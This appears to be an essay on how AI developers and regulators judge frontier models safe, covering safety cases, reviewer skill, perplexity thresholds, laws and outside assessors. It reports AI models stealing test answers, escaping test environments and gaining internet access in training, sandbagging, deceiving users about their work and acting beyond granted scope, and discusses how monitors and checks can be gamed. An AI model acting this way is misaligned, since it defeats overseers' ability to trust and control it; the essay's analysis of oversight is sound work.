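| Will someone use the model to cause a catastrophe? | No past catastrophes to compare | Mostly conjecture | Rare, and too late to help |

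A formula should do well on the first question, and reviewers could develop skill at the second if developers published what later teams achieved. Neither formulas nor reviewers have a track record on the third.

Even a long run of approvals provides little evidence about such rare events. Suppose a careful reviewer approves only models with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, while a careless one approves models with a 1% chance. After 50 approvals, the careful reviewer has about a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one about 60%. A clean record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the careful reviewer as with the careless one. Near misses would provide more data, but reviewers would still need a reason to think that whatever prevents near misses also prevents catastrophes.

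Experts have done poorly at forecasting large, unprecedented events in other fields. Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-term political and economic forecasts for fifteen years, and Kahneman and Klein report that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting political events. They blame the subject more than the experts, because history depends on too many accidents to forecast reliably.

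Forecasters have also been badly wrong about AI progress over short periods, even though developers measure it often. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI models would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. Their central forecast was about 13%, and the best model reached about 50%. One early failure on one test does not establish an error rate for today's forecasts, but it is some reason to distrust a safety case that relies on experts' confidence that a model will not gain an ability for another year.

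Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew each one. Reports from the training school showed that his unit's predictions were nearly worthless, yet the feeling remained. He and Klein also warn that people become overconfident when their evidence is flimsy and repetitive. A reviewer who reads the results of 200 more failed tasks, run by the same team with the same prompts, could easily feel much surer without having learned much.

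### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force Nimrod that was lost to a fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

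Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's explanation that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

Their assumption was an inductive inference from 30 years of successful flights to the safety of the next one. It was justified only if the past flights had exposed everything that could go wrong. The flights did not show this, because a fire risk can exist for decades before it brings an aircraft down. The argument broke no rule of logic, so a program that checked only its form would not have found the error.

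Supporters of fixed rules can cite the Nimrod safety case, in which experienced engineers and an independent adviser exercised their judgement and still missed the danger. Supporters of judgement can answer that the trouble came from treating the case as a form to complete. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave puts much of the blame on leadership, culture and priorities, and also mentions budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. Many of his 84 recommendations aimed to clarify responsibilities and simplify processes, which would help under either approach.

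An inquiry like this is also limited as evidence in two ways. Haddon-Cave knew that the aircraft had caught fire, so he knew which risk the safety case's writers should have found, whereas they had to pick it out from many others. And inquiries follow accidents, so they provide little evidence of how often safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. The practitioners' confidence may not be good evidence, since Meehl's clinicians also trusted their own methods.

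### Whether arguing for safety distorts reasoning

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case began by believing that the aircraft was safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage this because their writers have to support a conclusion chosen in advance. Confirmation bias means that people tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe and search less hard for evidence against it. Leveson thinks analysts should set out to show that a system is unsafe. Developers can include that search in a safety case by looking for defeaters, but an engineer who has spent a year arguing that a system is safe may not search thoroughly.

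Ryan Greenblatt applies a similar criticism to AI companies in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He says that writing a safety case would have bad "epistemic effects" on researchers, making them worse at finding out what is true, because they would be trying to argue that a model is safe while under pressure to make the company look good. He also thinks the company would very likely go ahead even if they failed to make a good case.

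He would have companies publish a risk report instead. It would gather all the significant evidence for and against risk, including security incidents, misaligned behaviour, broken commitments and the views of employees. Outside experts without a financial interest would comment on the evidence and on anything the company had removed before publication. The report would not have to state how large the risk is, because informed people disagree so much about that.

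Greenblatt raises a serious objection to his own proposal. Developers control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for more. A lack of evidence counts against release if developers have to make a safety case, but in favour of release if critics have to find evidence of danger. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but he expects that they would write bad safety cases and that pointing out the flaws would not lead anyone to act. He would still include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

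Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's criticism fits "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what a company has already decided. In established practice, they say, a safety case comes from continuous risk management. Engineers identify hazards, reduce them where they can and record the remaining risk, so they already collect evidence of danger. Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is repeating an old argument within safety engineering, and their own criticism of AI safety cases, more than refuting the method.

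That is a good answer to the claim that safety cases must distort reasoning, but it is less convincing about incentives. Greenblatt is predicting what AI companies will do, and the Nimrod safety case became a paper exercise in an industry where safety cases were already established. Feakins and colleagues also mention an earlier proposal to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected. Changing the document's name or starting point would not remove the pressure on the people who write it, and Greenblatt accepts that companies might play down the dangers in a risk report too.

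One team's experience counts against the prediction. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes writing a safety case for a model in use, after two years of work that included cases for hypothetical models. He says his team's focus changed dramatically and usefully because they had to establish what security and evidence the company really had. But this is the team's own view of its work, and people can learn a lot about their safeguards while also becoming too sure that a model is safe. A fairer test would be to give two groups the same evidence with problems planted in it, ask one group to argue that the model is safe and the other to list the evidence on both sides, and compare how many of the problems each group reported.

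### Checks that people learn to pass

Meehl's formulas had a further advantage that a safety check may lack, because the patients whose behaviour they predicted were not adjusting their test answers to suit the formula. When people know how a check works and want to pass it, its results can stop reflecting what it was meant to measure.

Volkswagen engineers wrote software for the company's diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test was running. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. The official test was a fixed procedure, and the laboratories could have followed every instruction without finding the fault.

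This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of dangerous models. A developer whose model fails the check adjusts the training and tries again. If every version is still dangerous and has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the first 20 passes is about 64%. The developer may sincerely believe that the last adjustment solved the problem. A reviewer who sees only the final result will think the evidence is far stronger than it is, which is a reason to require developers to report every attempt.

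Training can have the same effect inside the model. Developers often reward models during training for passing automatic tests, which rewards any method that passes, including exploiting a flaw in the test. In METR's evaluation, a program that checked only the final answer would have scored GPT-5.6 Sol's stolen answer as a success. When a test measures a dangerous ability, a model looks safe if it fails, so a developer who trained a model until it failed the known tasks might teach it little more than to fail those tasks.

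Besides using fresh or secret tasks, a human inspector can change the questions after seeing the first answers. An inspector who noticed that a model failed every task in the same odd way could ask for a test that nobody had planned. But developers can also learn to please inspectors, for instance by writing in a reassuring style, and a thick, professional-looking document can reassure them without containing much evidence. Developers find it harder to prepare for an inspector who can ask anything, but also harder to know what will be enough.

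### AI models as reviewers

An AI model could combine some strengths of fixed procedures and expert judgement. It can read a long argument in ordinary English, which a logic program cannot, and it can review hundreds of cases without tiring. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar et al., 2025) tested four models released between May 2024 and May 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tests used four assurance cases (safety cases or similar arguments about security and reliability) from medicine, computing and the car industry.

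Each model reviewed each case in four ways, assessing whether the argument was understandable, whether it followed the rules of its notation, whether its claims were complete enough to express the argument, and whether it withstood criticism. The researchers tried a plain instruction, one with step-by-step guidance, and one that also included an example of a finished human review. They repeated everything five times, because the same model can answer the same question differently, and obtained 960 reviews.

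The models sometimes found real gaps. The safety case for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief included the claim that the danger of an overdose "is mitigated". DeepSeek-R1 flagged the lack of support for this claim and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. A member of the research team rated all the reviews and judged most of those produced with step-by-step guidance to be informative.

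The models also made mistakes that a much simpler program would avoid. Some of the cases used the same label for two different items, which the notation forbids. The models sometimes missed duplicates, even when told to list them all, although a short script could find every one. They also referred to items that weren't in the case. A developer should use the script for this part of a review.

The models gave similar ratings on average, and most of those averages were close to the middle of a five-point scale. But they tended not to agree about particular cases. Yu and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

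κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters agreed 46% of the time and would have agreed 40% of the time by chance, kappa would be 0.06/0.60, or 0.1. Perfect agreement gives 1. The models' values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so they agreed about as often as chance would predict. This form of kappa counts ratings of 2 and 3 as a complete disagreement, so it may overstate how far apart the models are when nearly all the ratings are in the middle. Even so, a developer could not treat the four models as copies of one procedure.

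Yu and colleagues could rate only how informative, coherent and useful the reviews seemed, not how accurate they were, because they had no agreed list of the faults in each case. Their models are also well behind today's, which may do much better. Researchers could measure accuracy by planting faults in good safety cases and counting how many each reviewer finds. If human experts reviewed the same cases, this would allow a comparison like Meehl's, though only for the kinds of fault the researchers had thought to plant.

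If a later model did well in such a comparison, a regulator could fix its weights, prompt and random settings so that the same document always got the same verdict. That would meet the definition of a fixed procedure. But the verdict would depend on billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so a company that failed could not look up the rule it had broken. The model could write out its reasons, but those might not be what produced the verdict.

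Such a reviewer would be evidence against the view that only people can exercise this kind of skill. It would also disappoint people who want fixed procedures for their clear rules, because it would provide consistency without such rules. Polanyi would still be partly right, because the model would have a skill that nobody had managed to write down as instructions, as the nurses did before the researchers interviewed them.

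People would also have to choose the model and its prompt, and those choices affect the result. When Yu and colleagues added step-by-step guidance, GPT-4.1's average rating for how well the same cases followed the notation worsened from 2.7 to 3.45. A developer with access to the stored reviewer could also run it on successive drafts until one passed.

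## How developers and regulators decide in 2026

Most of the people who decide whether a frontier model is safe enough work for the company that built it. They follow written policies that fix part of the decision in advance, usually the level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. In the second half of 2026, after AI agents had escaped their test environments, OpenAI began to introduce safety cases and proposed a numerical measure of capability that all developers could share. Laws in California and the European Union require companies to explain their decisions but let them set most of the criteria.

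### Thresholds and the people who apply them

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found much the same plan in three developers' policies. Each company tests for dangerous abilities, tries to get the model to show its full ability in those tests, and commits to halt development or deployment if its safeguards cannot manage the risk.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability if it could introduce new ones. A High model must have safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model must also have them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

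The framework sets the duties for each level, but people still have to judge whether a model has reached that level and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's management makes the final decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not increase, which someone at OpenAI would also have to judge.

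OpenAI also uses judgement earlier, when it chooses which abilities get thresholds. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified in 2025. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, did not, and OpenAI listed it as a subject for research. Measurability is a sensible condition for a threshold, but a model that sandbagged well could score below every threshold, and sandbagging is one of the main reasons to doubt line 3 of the four-line argument.

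### Safety cases for training

Thresholds for release do not prevent damage that a model does while the company is still training or testing it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The guidelines do not cover deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

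Software could carry out several of the guidelines without further judgement. Developers should keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, and hide a model's reasoning from the programs that grade it. A monitor should pause a run automatically when it detects a serious problem. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a limit above which the run cannot continue. This last check is a fixed procedure once someone has chosen the limit, but a low rate is hard to interpret because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

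Other guidelines rely on human review. OpenAI wants staff to review training data by hand and to write dissents before a run begins, explaining how it might go wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who comments on AI in his newsletter thezvi, reports that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist have to approve a run. He would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a barrier stops it. If the log included only successful escapes, a model that often tries to escape could look well behaved to later reviewers.

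Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that the guidelines rely on a list of risks that may be incomplete.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the "new processes" that OpenAI said it had introduced by 18 November. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next of three stages.

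| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training | Mostly containment and monitoring, because nobody is yet sure of the model's alignment |
| Internal deployment | On employees' practical work, with access to company systems | More on alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring whenever the model uses tools |
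| External deployment | With people and organisations outside OpenAI | More on alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

The stages and the need for a review at each one are fixed, but reviewers judge whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. OpenAI says its determinations "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group and come under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone must also decide which ones do.

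OpenAI has automated parts of its incident response. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September by exploiting a misconfigured network service, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving a stop order. A machine can carry out that order the same way every time, but restarting is harder to automate because somebody has to decide whether the repairs are good enough.

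### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due about a month after GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two sets of alignment tests. One set measured deception, and the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. The other measured "scope authorization", and the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

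The tests and the comparison with GPT-6 Astra gave OpenAI concrete results to work from. With a comparison, nobody needs to settle how honest a model must be in absolute terms, but small declines can add up. A company that accepted a 5% rise in deception with each new version would have accepted a 63% rise after ten versions.

In the published explanation, Jain gives no score that the model had to reach and attributes the decision only to the company. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and management would have decided. But that framework's thresholds concern dangerous abilities such as hacking, while GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults were in its behaviour. On the published account, people at OpenAI judged the model's behaviour not good enough and held it back, though no capability threshold required this.

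OpenAI has described its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in two ways. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. In November the company said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both can be true, because people do not want an assistant that lies about its work. But because business and safety reasons both favoured holding the model back, the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers wanted but safety staff thought dangerous.

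The company hopes to build later versions of GPT-6 by giving the same base model more reinforcement learning. Its engineers will know, as they train, which tests the last model failed, so a better score on the same tests would be weaker evidence of honesty than a good score on new ones.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a firmer promise. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), which compares the three companies' commitments, quotes it. Anthropic was to write an "affirmative case", in effect a safety case, identifying the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would take high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

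Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, is built around public safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic must now judge the size of its lead as well as its own safeguards, and that lead depends on rivals' unreleased models.

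The risk reports resemble the documents that Greenblatt recommended in place of safety cases, but a report does not determine what the company does next. In November Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. The company said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Its public statements are not binding either. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had called in September for the industry to slow down, but Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that his call did not describe its own development or release timelines.

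Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses test scores to determine when a committee must act, and leaves the committee to decide what to do. The company defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards, and sets alert thresholds on tests to warn it before a model reaches one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a body such as the AGI Safety Council reviews and approves a response plan. Under the September 2025 version, the company also reviews a safety case before publicly launching a model that has reached a critical level.

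All three companies leave the final decision to their own people, and one company might accept a risk that another would refuse. Their thresholds are also hard to compare, because each company writes its own definitions and mostly runs its own tests.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, included his proposal in a broader plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and would let developers raise those limits as safety techniques improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

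A language model reads text as a series of tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Suppose it gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next. Its log-perplexity is the average

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ... + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and its perplexity is e^*L*. This is the same kind of loss as in Solomonoff's method, with natural logarithms in place of logarithms to base 2. If a model gives the next two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, *L* is about 1.04 and the perplexity about 2.8. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

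OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists several of the results. The third column below converts them into the probability that a model typically assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that appeared |
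|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-open questions in mathematics |
| Expected in future | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Perplexity has several advantages as a shared measure. Most tests become useless once every leading model scores close to 100%, whereas perplexity can keep falling. Testers can also measure it without clever prompts or tools, which avoids much of the doubt about elicitation that surrounds line 3. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that the measure works no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves. A METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it much better than limiting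 computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers.

The values are hard to compare across laboratories, as Pachocki accepts. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first model scores 0.91 per token, the same as GPT-4, and the second scores 0.70, at the edge of the range where OpenAI expects new abilities. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring the loss per byte of text, which would remove this difference.

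Companies would also have to use the same test data, which Microsoft has shown can work. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample, split the text the same way, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek site Infocom, the sample is OpenAI's internal code and outsiders cannot verify the figures. Outsiders could check results on a public sample, but that sample could end up in a company's training data and make its model look better at prediction than it was.

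A deeper objection is that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's admission that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own perplexity figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after the prediction stage. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's perplexity, the limit would have allowed years of large improvements.

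No one knows why a particular ability appears at a particular perplexity. Pachocki says that no one could have predicted which abilities would emerge at which values, and he does not know what to expect at 0.70. In Norton's terms, the fact that would warrant the inference is missing. A few data points from one company's models support the general expectation that better predictors will be more capable, but not the claim that 0.72 is safe and 0.69 is dangerous. Perplexity also has a minimum, because no model can predict text perfectly, but no one knows what that minimum is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller reductions in perplexity will accompany larger jumps in ability. A limit on perplexity would then need to be more precise, and it would be harder to know where to set it.

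Pachocki and OpenAI would both combine perplexity with other evaluations. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to concern "monitorability", meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. Reuters reported that his proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

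If developers agreed that a monitor must catch 95% of known attempts to cheat, a program could calculate the percentage, but somebody would have to judge whether those attempts resemble the ones a more capable model would make. OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Perplexity therefore seems better suited to triggering a review than to deciding its outcome. Even as a trigger, it would need to be paired with tests of finished models, or the next advance in reasoning could go unnoticed.

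### Hard standards or case-by-case argument

A perplexity limit would be a hard standard. Clymer and colleagues favour such standards, but Feakins and colleagues think they defeat the purpose of a safety case. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, argues by contrast that developers cannot meet licensing requirements that nobody has stated. If a government licensed a model only when its safety case was convincing, a company could spend months on the case without knowing what would convince the official who read it.

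Ball's objection is strongest where officials can refuse a licence without giving reasons. British nuclear operators also depend on inspectors' judgement, but they have published principles and decades of precedent to go by. Frontier developers have no comparable record. Officials would slowly create one if they published reasons for each decision, though models change so fast that early decisions might be poor guides by the time there were enough of them.

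Regulators could also standardise the evidence and let developers make their own argument from it. In September OpenAI wrote that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for technical safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. For the four-line argument, a standard might require ten attempts at each task, a token budget large enough that scores have stopped rising, and a second elicitation team from outside the company. Developers would know in advance what to supply, which answers much of Ball's complaint. They would still have to argue that the tasks cover what the harm requires, and a reviewer would have to judge that argument. The risk is that companies would do only the minimum and skip a test that the standard left out.

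OpenAI could have decided on GPT-6.1 Astra more quickly, without weighing competing considerations, if it had promised never to release a model that scored worse than its predecessor on deception. But that rule would also block a model that was slightly less frank about trivial matters and fixed a dangerous security flaw. It would not stop a model that was equally deceptive and far more capable of doing harm with its deceptions. Such rules are useful for holding back a release until somebody has investigated the reason for a bad score, provided that a good score does not count as permission to release.

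### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The Act defines catastrophes precisely, for example as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. But it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, and it doesn't require any official to approve the company's reasoning.

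The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework. The penalty gives written promises some force, but it also gives developers a reason to write vague ones. A promise to keep risk "acceptably low" is much harder to break than a promise to stop at a stated score.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a safety case. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk. In the report, it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A developer using the four-line argument might have to write that the argument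 would fail if a cheaper way to retrain the model appeared. The company sets its own risk levels, which must be measurable, and the AI Office can question its reasoning.

Such a report is close to what Buhl and colleagues mean by a safety case. The Californian law is mainly about whether the public can see how a company makes its decisions. OpenAI's governance framework is meant to satisfy both. It covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. A model that escapes during training, before any deployment, seems not to be covered, although OpenAI's other policies do apply to it.

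Illinois has also adopted an audit law. Auditors could check a company's records against the steps it promised to take. This is fairly mechanical, but a company could pass by following a poor framework exactly. To catch that, an auditor would have to judge whether the framework itself was adequate, which would require knowing a good deal about frontier models.

On 30 November Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved its guardrails. If the court agreed, it would still have to decide who the third party should be and what it should look for.

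### Outside assessors and the planned standards body

Developers usually ask outside assessors narrower questions than whether a model is safe enough. For example, METR evaluated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do by itself. But METR has also reviewed a complete argument. In 2025 it read Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, including passages withheld from the public. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning. Those criticisms are valuable because they help readers judge how well the argument supports its conclusion, which they could not learn from METR's agreement alone.

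Apollo Research mostly tests whether models deceive people or scheme against them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo found so much deception in an early version that it advised against releasing that version, even within Anthropic. The decision was Anthropic's, and it trained the model further before releasing a later version.

Assessors can judge only what a developer lets them see. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like its employees have, and that Altman also supported giving evaluators access. Evaluators who work inside a company can investigate a doubt in its internal records instead of waiting for the company to choose which records to show them. But they may come to share the staff's assumptions, so rotating them or having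 someone elsewhere review their conclusions would help.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

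Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the planned authority is based on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA works under a federal regulator and can fine brokers and bar them from the business. A voluntary body without such backing could do little to a company that chose to leave. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, arguing that each company should be responsible for its own products.

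According to a fuller account by Li Jia for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and accredit independent auditors. Members of the working group had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does so, but some members thought the center lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests.

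SAFA would also set the benchmarks for which models need an assessment. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be included at first, though their models could be covered if they became capable enough. Critics worry that the leading companies could use the standards to keep competitors out. The names under discussion for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Both know the subject well, but Christiano would be advising on standards for a company he helps govern, and Barnes on the accreditation of auditors that might include her own organisation.
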